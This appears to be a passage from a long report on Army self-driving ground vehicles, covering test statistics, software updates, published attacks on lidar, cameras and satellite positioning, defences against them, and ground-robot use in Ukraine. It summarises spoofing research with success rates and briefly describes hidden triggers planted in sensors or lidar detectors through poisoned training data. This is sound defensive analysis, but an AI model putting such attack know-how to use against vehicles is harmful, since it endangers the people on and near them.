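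A company with thousands of simulated drives ready to run could do much of this in one night. Kodiak doesn't say how its engineers tested the button. A light check may well have been enough for a pickup on a closed course, but it would not be enough for a convoy of driverless trucks on a public road.

Frequent updates also leave fewer test miles on each version of the software. Suppose a vehicle drives 50 miles a day for two weeks without a failure. If the software stays the same, engineers can use all 700 miles to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the vehicle fails less than once every 233 miles. If they change the driving software every night, the final version has driven only 50 miles, and they can claim only that it fails less than once every 17 miles. They can count some of the earlier miles if they can show that a change did not affect the driving, so careful records make fast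 updating safer and more valuable. Applied Intuition's live updates during the exercise in Louisiana raise this problem.

### Getting data back and updates out

A fleet of self-driving vehicles needs to send data to its developers and receive software updates. If one truck mistakes a shadow for a ditch, the developers need the recording to find the cause, and every other truck with that software needs the fix. Under the Army autonomy office's plan, as described in Inside Unmanned Systems, three project teams each work with one division. Each team collects data from its division's robots, retrains the software and sends updates back, potentially to units in combat.

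In May 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office chose Applied Intuition to build Autonomy Factory, a shared platform for the same purpose. According to Applied Intuition (2026), program offices and developers will use it to collect data from fielded systems and to test and certify software. A common set of simulated tests would help the Army compare vendors. But Applied Intuition also sells driving software, so the Army should make sure that someone outside the company can inspect the tests and that rivals' data stay private.

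Even short recordings are hard to send by radio. At the rate DARPA's buggies record data, the 30 seconds around a single intervention take up about 33 gigabytes, and sending that over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take more than seven hours. A robot could instead transmit a short note with the time, place, software version and reason for the intervention, and keep the recording on disk until it returned.

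But some robots will get stuck, blow up or be captured, and developers will lose their disks. Those disks probably recorded the mistakes that developers most need to see, so a model retrained only on data from the vehicles that returned would learn too little about what stopped the others. The short notes help because they at least show where a robot was and what it was doing before it disappeared. Encryption would keep the enemy from reading a captured disk.

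One bad update can disable every vehicle at once, so companies usually install a new version on a few vehicles and wait before giving it to the rest. A commander who faces a new enemy trick may not want to wait, and may end up with two versions in one convoy that brake differently for the same obstacle. Each vehicle must also verify that an update came from the developer, or the enemy could send its own.

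### The argument over speed

Brown wants to build the whole purchasing system around episodes like the ten-day conversion. "Soldiers—not paperwork—decide what's valuable," Brown wrote, and the next stage of investment should follow automatically when soldiers show in the field that something works. Slow procedures had left soldiers waiting for equipment, and Susan Fung, a deputy project manager for the Army, told Hames that playing it completely safe is often "the most dangerous thing a leader can do".

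They have a point. The Army spent six years on the Robotic Combat Vehicle and fielded nothing. At the autonomy office's briefing in Detroit, a man who had worked on Army robots for years asked, "Is this just another reset?" Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who runs the office, answered that private investment and a new way of buying had changed the situation. The squad vehicle program suggests that moving fast does not by itself prevent another reset. The Army awarded contracts for one vehicle in August 2025, dropped it in September and had settled on another by August 2026.

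Soldiers are the best judges of whether a robot is useful, but neither they nor anyone else can judge rare failures well from a short trial. If a robot injures someone once every 2,000 miles on average, a unit that drives it 500 miles has a 78 percent chance of seeing no injuries. The unit could then honestly write an enthusiastic report that provides almost no evidence about that risk.

John Hufstedler, an Army product director, told Hames that the squad vehicle shows that "calculated risk works". The Army adapted a commercial truck, skipped most custom requirements and equipped the first unit within 24 months. But testers also drove the truck through the Arizona hills until the steering failed, and checking the repairs took seven more months of driving. Brown's rule would be easier to accept if soldiers' approval led to funding for that kind of testing before funding for a fleet.

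## Experiments that deceive sensors and satellite positioning

Testers found the squad vehicle's weak steering by driving it over rough ground until something broke, but an enemy would look for weaknesses on purpose. For about a decade, security researchers have studied how to make self-driving vehicles miss real obstacles, brake for false ones or lose track of where they are. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on these attacks and the defences against them. The attacks target civilian cars, drones and small robots, which carry the same kinds of sensor as the Army's new vehicles.

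### Average conditions and chosen ones

Safety evidence from a commercial fleet averages over the conditions its vehicles happen to meet. Suppose a truck's perception software misses a pale trailer parked across a wet road in low sun. If that combination occurs once in a million encounters with an obstacle, a truck with 1,000 encounters a day will meet it about once in three years. A highway operator could reasonably consider that risk negligible.

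Now suppose an opponent learns of the blind spot and recreates it at a bend on a supply route, with a trailer and a few buckets of water at the right hour. The trick works half the time. For each truck that reaches the bend, the chance of a miss is

P = s + (1 − s)p

where s is the attack's success rate and p is the natural rate of one in a million. The answer is 0.5000005, so the failure rate at the bend is practically the attack's success rate, however good the highway record was. If ten trucks pass and each has an independent chance, the odds that all ten notice the trailer are about one in a thousand.

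No enemy can arrange every encounter. If it arranges a share q of them, the overall miss rate is (1 − q)p + qs. With q at one in 10,000, the trucks miss about 51 obstacles in every million, about fifty times the civilian figure. Millions of highway miles give a good estimate of p but no information about s or q. The value of q depends on how easily the enemy can reach the route.

A trick that stops one self-driving truck will probably stop others running the same software, because they share the same flaws, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. The enemy can also choose where to use the trick, such as on a bend above a ravine.

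This reasoning can go too far, since mines also stop crewed trucks and nobody expects a vehicle to survive everything. An attack also has to succeed at several steps. The equipment has to reach the sensor, the false data have to hold up against data from other sensors, and the planner has to react as the attacker hopes. If each step works 80 percent of the time, the whole attack works 51 percent of the time. Many experiments test only one step, so their success rates are often too high to use as estimates for a whole attack.

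### Erased and invented objects in lidar data

A laser aimed at a lidar can hide the true reflections of its pulses or add false ones. Early demonstrations used slow vehicles at short range. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), researchers partly hid a traffic cone from a car that started five metres away and approached at about 5 km/h.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test. On a straight, flat private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. A roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. With a Livox sensor, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. If a car first detects someone in its lane at 20 metres, it hits them at nearly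 40 km/h, assuming the same half-second delay and hard braking as in the earlier robotaxi example.

The team also attacked a Hesai lidar that marks its pulses so that it can reject pulses from other sources. At 60 km/h, the software missed the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres and half the time between 20 and 30 metres. But it also missed the pedestrian 51 percent of the time at 20 to 30 metres without any attack, so the laser made no measurable difference there. Between 30 and 40 metres, the attack raised the share of misses from 47 to 87 percent. Published success rates for such attacks therefore need to be compared with how often the software fails without one.

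Sato and colleagues then attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source stack. The vehicle had stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when it was not under attack, but during the attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another run, the team projected a phantom wall, and the vehicle stopped and did not move while the attack lasted. The phantom wall worked on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and newer models that vary their timing defeat that method. The vehicle also used a fairly simple method of detecting obstacles in lidar data, so the crash shows little about stacks that also rely on radar and cameras.

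Researchers have used a laser to hide objects from lidar outdoors, but so far only on a flat road, with the sensor's height known to the attacker. The beam was about ten centimetres across, and a vehicle on a rutted track bounces by more than that. The researchers think an attacker with more equipment could follow the bouncing at low speed. An enemy with a clear view from 110 metres could fire a rocket instead, so a laser would be attractive mainly to an attacker who wants the truck intact or wants a crash to look like an accident.

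The device located its target by the lidar's own infrared light at 100 metres or more, while a method using an ordinary camera failed at 10 metres. A robot that scans its surroundings with lidar may therefore reveal itself to anyone with a suitable infrared camera, even if nobody ever attacks a military lidar this way, and robotaxi companies have no reason to measure that risk.

### Patches that mislead cameras

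Researchers can print patterns that make a neural network overlook or mislabel the objects they appear on. Much of this work concerns traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. The attacks worked every time on certain functions, but that success did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

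The researchers suggest that one major reason may be that the cars store a sign in memory once they detect it. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 90 percent of camera frames, and the camera captures 20 frames as the car approaches. If the frames are independent and a single detection is enough, the patch has to succeed 20 times in a row. The chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, whereas a laboratory that scores each frame separately would report a 90 percent success rate.

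Off-road there are few signs to hide, so an enemy would more likely want to conceal soldiers or vehicles. Zhang and colleagues note that designers prepare a patch in advance, while distance, angle and light keep changing as the vehicle moves. A pattern printed on a jacket also doesn't hide the wearer's shape from lidar, though some researchers have built objects that deceive cameras and lidar at once. For now, precise patches mostly need laboratory conditions or close knowledge of the target. Traditional camouflage such as netting and foliage may be the greater risk, because it works from many angles and rarely appears in training data from city streets.

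Attacks using brief images have been more successful. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes earlier work in which phantom images shown for a split second fooled driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye. A human driver using those systems can ignore a phantom, but a driverless truck has nobody to do that.

### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very faint signals, which a nearby transmitter can drown out or imitate at higher power. Southwest Research Institute's 2019 white paper, *Legal Over-the-Air Spoofing of GPS and the Resulting Effects on Autonomous Vehicles*, describes tests of both attacks on a real self-driving vehicle. When engineers shifted its apparent position by up to about ten metres, the vehicle steered the other way to compensate, so they could make it change lanes or leave the road. When they jammed the signal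 instead, it steered randomly. US law forbids broadcasting false GPS signals without permission, so the team placed its device on top of the vehicle's antenna. The test therefore shows how a vehicle that depends on GPS behaves once it has been deceived, but not how easily an enemy could deceive it from a distance.

Most modern stacks blend satellite readings with lidar and motion sensors, and give more weight to whichever seems more certain. In the simplest case, the weight on a new satellite reading is

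K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the vehicle's own estimate and R is that of the satellite reading. If the vehicle knows its position to within 10 centimetres and the satellite reading is good to 30, K is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. A false reading moves the estimate by only a tenth of the error. If lidar matching goes badly and the vehicle's own uncertainty grows to 60 centimetres, K rises to 0.8. Software usually discards readings that lie too far from its estimate, but the allowed distance also grows with the uncertainty.

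Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this weakness in Apollo, the stack from the Chinese company Baidu. Blending did help, since in 71 percent of cases even the strongest attack moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, and leaving the road would have taken more than 90. In some periods of uncertainty, however, the false signal dominated the estimate and Apollo began to reject the sensors that were correct. An attacker who waited for such periods and had two minutes could push the vehicle off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts. The team used six recorded drives rather than a moving car, and assumed the attacker could follow the vehicle and track it precisely.

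Later work made the attack faster. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that acceleration and high-speed cruising make blended positioning easier to mislead, on Apollo and on a second system. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, puts the success rate of their off-road attack at 82 percent. The setting may matter even more for the Army, because lidar matching needs distinct features such as kerbs and walls. In open desert, the periods of uncertainty that Shen and colleagues had to wait for could be the normal state.

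Jammertest, an annual event in northern Norway, hosts outdoor tests with real signals. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that in 2024 strong jamming reached as far as 73 kilometres, and the false signals that followed deceived smartphones in most tests. Some positions stayed correct because of hills, blocked signals and the weaker power of the false signals. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes a receiver at Jammertest whose time and position jumped once the false signal was strong enough, then returned to normal soon after the signal ended.

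A vehicle can notice a sudden jump in its satellite position more easily than a slow drift. *Robust GNSS Systems for Automated Mobility* (Mendes and Margreiter, 2025) reports drifts of 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second in authorised tests at a German site. At 0.5 metres per second, a vehicle's position is off by a lane's width after seven seconds and by 100 metres after little more than three minutes.

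Satellite deception now occurs outside the laboratory. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe false-position patterns seen around the world, most commonly circular tracks, and jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. An attacker can deceive satellite positioning without a view of the vehicle's sensors and can affect many vehicles at once. Steering one truck into a ditch remains difficult because the attacker has to know where the truck is, but sending a convoy that follows waypoints down the wrong valley requires much less precision.

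### Cardboard, mirrors and smoke

An enemy may not need electronics to deceive a self-driving vehicle. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which cardboard and ordinary signs misled lidar software, and others in which objects placed at selected spots made a planner brake or detour without good reason. Comparing sensors doesn't help against the planner attack, because the object is real and every sensor detects it. The attack exploits the planner's caution, a weakness similar to the one that made the Army's trucks stop at speed bumps in Saudi Arabia.

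Some of these tricks depend on one product's rules, whereas a log across the track works against almost any vehicle. In one experiment, objects placed around a parked car led the software to predict that the car would move, and the test vehicle braked hard. Apollo makes no such prediction for a stationary car, so the same arrangement should fail against it.

Mirrors are another cheap way to deceive lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that they can redirect a lidar's beam so that it misses a real object or detects a false one. Mirrors need no power and emit no signal, but they must be at the right angle to the lidar, and that angle changes as the vehicle moves.

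A British and Japanese team found by accident that decoys have unpredictable effects. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart built from off-the-shelf parts. When the team stood a life-like picture of a car in front of the cart, its software often labelled the panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. It also labelled laboratory equipment a fridge. The cart sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single mistaken brake command brought it to a complete halt. The simulator had revealed neither the poor detection nor the forced halt. An attacker would have struggled to make the cart follow a particular path, but could have used almost anything to stop it.

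Smoke and dust seem to have attracted less attention from security researchers, perhaps because engineers treat them as bad weather. Smoke can impair lidar more than human sight, because a lidar pulse has to cross it twice. A person can just make out a dark object when about 2 percent of its contrast gets through the smoke. If the smoke blocks infrared as well as it blocks visible light, it lets through only 2 percent of 2 percent, or 0.04 percent, of a lidar pulse on the round trip over the same distance. Thick smoke close to the sensor also reflects pulses, and the software may mistake it for a wall. Radar gets through most smoke and dust, but it is poor at telling a bush from a boulder, and armies have smoke that blocks radar as well.

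These methods would still work in the field because they need little precision. Armies already use smoke, and the Army wants robots that lay it, so a robot may well have to drive through smoke from its own side. Smoke would also blind the driver of a crewed truck, so the useful test is to compare crewed and uncrewed trucks in the same smoke. Kodiak's report of a run through "thick dust" doesn't include that comparison.

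### What the defences cost

Combining several kinds of sensor is the most obvious defence, but researchers have rarely tested attacks against it. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only four targeted a system that combined sensors. The published success rates are therefore probably too high for a vehicle that does so.

The benefit of using several sensors depends on the rule for combining their readings. Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and an enemy attacks all three, with an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each.

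| The vehicle stops if an obstacle appears to | Enemy hides a real obstacle | Enemy stops the vehicle with a false one |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor | 3% | 66% |
| at least two sensors | 22% | 22% |
| all three sensors | 66% | 3% |

A robotaxi company will tend to prefer the top row, since a needless stop does it little harm. Under fire, the Army might prefer the middle row, but would have to accept more collisions. Extra sensors also cost money, and lidar and radar give off energy that an enemy can detect. A robot that switches them off to hide has only its cameras left and can't check them against the other sensors.

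Consistency checks flag physically implausible data, such as an object that appears from nowhere. Sato and colleagues expect their attack to be easy to spot because it leaves a distinctive scatter of random points. The vehicle must still choose a response. A mirror or darkness can cause a lidar to detect something that the camera does not, and *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a cautious vehicle may then brake hard in an emergency stop. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down. An attacker may want either response on a road within range of enemy guns.

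False alarms limit how sensitive such checks can be. At ten frames a second, a check that wrongly fires once in 100,000 frames interrupts the drive about every three hours. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the golf cart brake only after several brake signals in a row. Waiting for three frames would remove many false alarms, but at 25 mph a vehicle travels more than three metres in that time.

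Checks on satellite positioning compare the reported position with an independent source. Shen, Luo and colleagues used the lane lines in camera images and caught every attack on their recorded drives with no false alarms, but a field has no lane lines. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) uses positions from mobile phone networks, which may not exist near a front line. Comparing the movement reported by satellite positioning with the vehicle's own motion should transfer better to military use. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, detected both attacks in one dataset within four readings, though two attacks are very few. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a careful attacker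 can keep the false track consistent with the vehicle's real movements and the road network, so it adds a comparison with camera images.

A vehicle can also do without satellites for a while. Mendes and Margreiter kept the position error under two metres through outages of up to 20 seconds by adding motion sensors and lidar. Motion sensors alone drift quickly. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of

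½bt²

after t seconds. With b at 0.01 m/s², the error is two metres after 20 seconds and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Better sensors reduce b, at a price, and counting wheel turns helps until the wheels slip in mud. For a long drive the vehicle needs to recognize its surroundings, with cameras or lidar. DARPA's buggies navigated without GPS, so this is feasible. But cameras struggle in darkness and smoke, and lidar positioning has its own weakness. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes laser attacks on real ground vehicles that produced errors of more than 4.2 metres in three popular positioning methods.

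Making signals and sensors harder to spoof would help. US military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals that an enemy can jam but not readily imitate. Europe's Galileo satellites offer civilian users a way to authenticate navigation data, which Mendes and Margreiter found makes spoofing harder but does not prevent it. Lidar makers could use more elaborate pulse patterns to identify their own signals, but Sato and colleagues point out that the extra pulses mean more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

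### Code and parts that an enemy can buy

Many of these experiments used products that researchers had bought or downloaded. Sato's team bought commercial lidars and measured how they scan. Shen and colleagues had a working copy of Apollo's positioning software without its source code, and found that an attacker could identify effective attack settings in half a day, with success rates above 80 percent. A foreign intelligence service could do the same with any product sold openly. American companies guard their driving software more closely than Baidu guarded Apollo, but their trucks use public roads, where anyone can leave a cardboard box at the roadside and watch which trucks brake. An enemy will also capture some vehicles during a war.

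Secret government software such as the Kernel would be harder for an enemy to obtain, but fewer outsiders would have looked for its faults. Sato and colleagues warned car companies that use lidar before publishing, and a company that fixes a fault for its robotaxis can fix it for the Army too. A reasonable compromise is to assume that the enemy has a copy of the software and test it accordingly. The Army could also use driving software from two suppliers in one convoy so that a single flaw doesn't stop every truck, though it would have to test both.

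Foreign-made sensors raise a different worry. Livox and Hesai, whose lidars appear in these experiments, are Chinese companies. Someone with access to a sensor's internal software could make it ignore certain objects after receiving a trigger, and the sensor would work normally until then. If the trigger is a single 32-bit number, a tester guessing at random has about a one-in-four-billion chance of finding it with each attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar danger in training data, where a few poisoned examples can plant a hidden trigger in a lidar detector. Ordinary test driving does not reveal either kind of trigger.

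Congress has restricted the Pentagon's use of lidar from companies tied to China. That removes the most obvious sources of risk, but an American lidar may still contain foreign chips and third-party code. Replacing a sensor, like moving one, also means the developer has to measure detection rates again, because the earlier results no longer apply. Buyers can't always rely on the documentation, either. Bloomfield's team had to work out some of the golf cart's wiring by trial and error because the documents didn't describe it.

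Attackers can also compromise a vehicle through software updates, even if it accepts only signed software. They can steal the developer's signing key or insert malicious code into the program before the developer signs it.

The Army is also connecting its machines to one another. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes Operation Jailbreak, which ran from May to August 2026. Companies broke into each other's systems so that drones, sensors, weapons and vehicles from different makers could exchange data, and the Army announced that the effort had "dismantled longstanding system silos". Soldiers need those connections, but the silos also slowed intruders down. If a truck accepts obstacle reports from another company's drone, an enemy who takes over the drone can stop the truck with false reports, without interfering with the truck's own sensors.

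## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

The experiments on sensors and satellite positioning mostly tested one attack at a time. In Ukraine, Russian forces use jammers, mines, rifles and aerial drones against ground robots, sometimes several on the same trip. Ukrainian units sent robots out more than 200,000 times in 2026, and no other war has produced evidence on this scale about how uncrewed ground vehicles perform against an enemy. However, soldiers steer most of these robots by remote control, so the record contains much less evidence about self-driving than its size suggests.

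### The missions and the fleet

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots from January to November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, or about one mission every 80 seconds. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives the ministry's monthly figures up to August, which rise each month.

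Units log each mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield management software, and specialists from Brave1, a government defence-technology body, check the entries. The entries also earn points that units can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to record trips they might once have left out. Better recording could account for part of the growth, though probably not for a fourfold rise. The 3rd Assault Brigade measures its robot deliveries by weight. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that they rose from 30 tons a month in January 2025 to 300 tons a month in January 2026.

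The number of robots in use is harder to establish because many of those delivered no longer exist. Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has delivered more than 4,000, according to *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026). In November 2025, the founder of a Ukrainian school for ground robotics forecast that the country would need to acquire 30,000 in 2026, according to Contrary Research.

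In the 3rd Assault Brigade, supply and evacuation make up about 95 percent of robot tasks, and combat about 2 percent. Robots also clear mines and support assaults. Some missions attract attention because they are unusual. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how, in the same month, another unit packed an old armoured troop carrier with explosives and drove it into Russian lines by remote control.

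Ground robots are used mostly for supply because the last few kilometres to the front are so dangerous. Trucks can reach a depot in the rear, but the load then moves to pickups, to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer reduces the amount a unit can carry and creates another pattern for Russian drone operators to notice. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

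### How long a robot lasts

Neither the ministry nor the manufacturers seem to have published an average lifespan for the robots. If a robot has the same chance p of destruction on every trip, it lasts 1/p trips on average, so a 5 percent risk gives 20 trips and a 25 percent risk gives four. The actual lifespan must vary greatly between a track ten kilometres behind the front and one within sight of Russian trenches.

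Bidochko reports that ground robots are often lost to mines, small-arms fire, broken communications, difficult terrain and first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. The best numbers on the drone threat concern Russian robots. Ukrainian drones struck more than 3,000 of them between January and mid-September 2026, including over 500 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). By late November the claim had passed 4,000. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compares this with the General Staff's own tally of 3,213 since 2022. The larger number probably counts all hits, including repeated hits on the same robot, while the smaller one probably counts confirmed losses. Even the smaller number shows that uncrewed vehicles without air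 cover are easy targets.

Mud and mechanical faults often lead to a robot's destruction. A thrown track on a test range delays engineers by an afternoon, but near the front it leaves the robot stuck until a drone finds it. Slow driving also gives drones more time to find a robot. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away, averaging 2 km/h including stops. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. If each hour in the open carries a 5 percent risk of destruction, a 12-hour trip succeeds 54 percent of the time and a three-hour trip 86 percent. Software that could drive over rough ground faster than a remote operator would therefore save robots, even if it made no other decisions.

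### Keeping hold of the robot

A jammer near a robot has an advantage over a distant operator because, in open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the robot and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Jamming interferes with the receiver, so a jammer near the robot mainly blocks incoming commands. The operator may still receive clear video from the robot after it stops responding.

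Relays shorten the distance the signal has to travel to the robot. In this example, a second radio one kilometre from the robot, on a mast, another robot or an aerial drone, would match the jammer's power, and changing frequencies or using a directional antenna might then be enough to overcome the jamming. A drone also has a line of sight over trees and low hills, but a small quadcopter that flies for 40 minutes would need 18 flights to cover the Bizon's 12 hours.

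Satellite terminals avoid most of this because their antennas point at the sky and pick up little signal from the ground. Ukrainian units rely heavily on Starlink, the low-orbit network run by the American company SpaceX.

Relying on Starlink has its own risk. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian troops began losing connections on Starshield, Starlink's military version, whenever a vehicle or aircraft went too fast. *Restrictions on Starlink* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports cut-offs at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. Ground robots usually drive more slowly than that, so the limit should not have disconnected them, but some of the aircraft that protect them fly faster. *ЗСУ скасовують операції через обмеження Starlink*, from Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, reports that Ukrainian forces cancelled operations because of the restrictions.

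Ukraine's defence ministry said the next morning that the system was working again, though Militarnyi found that service was still not fully restored on 16 October. Militarnyi attributes the restriction to a White House request. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, said the US government decides any limits, while an anonymous White House source denied involvement. Members of a Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi they had all known that a restriction like this would come sooner or later.

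A safety case therefore needs to examine the satellite link as closely as the brakes. A robot can pass every test and lose its link days later because someone in another country changed a setting. The US Army would have more say over a network that the Pentagon manages, but an ally that bought the same vehicle would not.

The enemy cannot jam a fibre-optic cable. The robot unwinds the cable from a spool as it drives and sends full video back through it, without radio emissions that could reveal its position. The length of fibre on the spool limits the robot's range, since a trip of 12 kilometres each way needs 24 kilometres of fibre unless the robot has another link for the return. Wheels, branches and shell fragments can also cut the cable.

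Short stretches of automatic driving can cover the remaining gaps in the link. When the link drops, the simplest response is to stop, which is also the commercial minimal risk condition, but this leaves the robot inside the jammed area. Reversing along the path it has just driven until the signal returns may be better, because that ground is known to be passable, at least for that vehicle. Continuing forward is harder because position errors build up. At 8 km/h a robot covers about 270 metres in two minutes, and if it measures its progress by counting wheel turns with a 2 percent error, it could end up more than five metres out of place, which is enough to miss the track.

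### How much of the driving is automatic

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Already in the Kill Zone* describes the vehicles as remotely operated and not fully autonomous. The ministry's mission count doesn't separate automatic driving from teleoperation. The longer automatic drives that have become public are recent and were reported as news.

In one case, a Ukrainian National Guard company's robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. The troops had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional map, and during the drive the crew was free to watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Robotaxi companies prepare a city in essentially the same way, so this commercial method seems to transfer to the front. However, somebody has to scan the route first, and the map quickly goes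 out of date because it will not show shell craters or mines that appear after the scan. This may be why the crew kept watching.

Tencore says its AI Kit drove robots over a 17-hour front-line route with the Achilles brigade. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) notes that the company now calls this the first operation of its kind in the world, although in November it had called its first combat mission, run in the summer, only "maybe" the first. How often a soldier took over during those 17 hours matters more than whether the operation was the first, because that count would show whether the software could free one operator to run several robots, as the US Army wants.

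### Forterra's Lancers

Forterra, one of the companies in the Army's squad vehicle program, has made the largest known American contribution. Forterra (2026) disclosed in July that it had sent 105 Lancers to Ukraine under a US government program. The Lancer is a Polaris Ranger, a commercial off-road vehicle, with Forterra's AutoDrive software and its own communications system. By the company's count, the fleet had driven more than 2,500 miles on more than 1,100 missions, carried 777,440 pounds and completed 52 casualty evacuations.

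Those totals average out to only about ten missions and 24 miles per Lancer over nine months, or little more than two miles per mission. Ukraine's other robots together ran far more missions, with about 66,000 for supply and evacuation in the first half of 2026 alone.

Crews also mainly teleoperated the vehicles in combat zones, according to a Ukrainian soldier whose TechCrunch interview The Next Web relays in *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026). The soldier said crews had to respond to enemy threats as they appeared, "which the autonomy doesn't know how to do yet". The soldier also praised the Lancer highly and wanted more of them, which makes the criticism more believable.

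The 2,500 miles are decent evidence that a Polaris chassis and its radios can be useful in a war, but weak evidence about AutoDrive. Even if the software had driven every mile without a serious failure, the rule used earlier for fatal crashes would support a claim of no more than about one failure per 830 miles. That is short of the 1,200-mile target the Army set for its crewed squad vehicle. In fact, crews lost some Lancers, particularly when the vehicles got stuck in deep mud and Russian forces could target them.

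The Lancer also needed rework after it arrived. Ukrainian troops were sceptical of the vehicle at first because of its unusual software, but changed their minds after it was modified in the field, according to *Украинские ВСУ используют американские вездеходы Lancer с интегрированным Starlink*, a Russian-language article on a Ukrainian news site. The change that made the vehicles operationally useful was a Starlink antenna, according to The Next Web. Forterra had gone from deciding to deploy to a first integrated field exercise in under 40 days, and that exercise apparently had not shown how much the crews would need a satellite link. The antenna made the vehicle easier to drive by hand but had little to do with the autonomy that Forterra sells.

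Forterra's evacuation figures don't clearly agree. The company reported 52 evacuation operations in July. In October a spokesperson told Ceder there had been 88 evacuation missions, but the Russian-language article, which covers the same first nine months as the July release, reports 88 wounded soldiers evacuated. Fifty-two trips could plausibly have carried 88 people, so the later figure may count patients rather than missions. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) repeats the company's claim as "dozens" of evacuations. The TechCrunch interview supports the account that the vehicles are in Ukraine and that soldiers value them, but it doesn't include an independent count of evacuations.

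### A risky robot against an exposed soldier

Ukrainian commanders may find a ground robot useful even if it fails on a large share of its trips, because they compare it with sending a person. A civilian vehicle that failed as often would be considered useless. In one case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to retrieve him, but the seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Bidochko argues that losing the six robots was justifiable compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground.

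The argument can be made more exact. If a robot has a chance q of destruction before it delivers its load, and the unit keeps sending robots until one arrives, it loses on average

q / (1 − q)

robots per delivery. With q at one half, that is one robot. Now let c be the number of casualties the unit would expect if soldiers carried the load instead. At c = 0.1, one casualty for every ten loads, the unit gives up ten robots to avoid one casualty. A simple Ukrainian robot might cost $20,000, so the price is about $200,000 per casualty avoided, and few armies would refuse that.

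The result depends on using the right alternative for c. Heavy aerial drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, and where they can do the job, the ground robot should be compared with the drone. Sometimes the alternative is to wait for fog. Because sending a robot risks little, units probably make some trips that nobody would have walked, so the total of 203,000 missions can overstate how many trips soldiers avoided. It can also understate that number, since a robot carrying 250 kilograms can replace several soldiers with rucksacks.

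Publicised stories are a poor guide to q. The rescue became famous because the seventh robot succeeded. If six robots had failed, no seventh had come, and the soldier had died, the brigade would have had little reason to publicise the attempt.

### A lost load and a stranded casualty

A unit can replace a lost load by sending another. If each robot has a 70 percent chance of arriving, three attempts give a 97 percent chance that at least one load gets through. Failed attempts cost money and delay the delivery, and the people waiting may go hungry for a night, but they are no more exposed than before.

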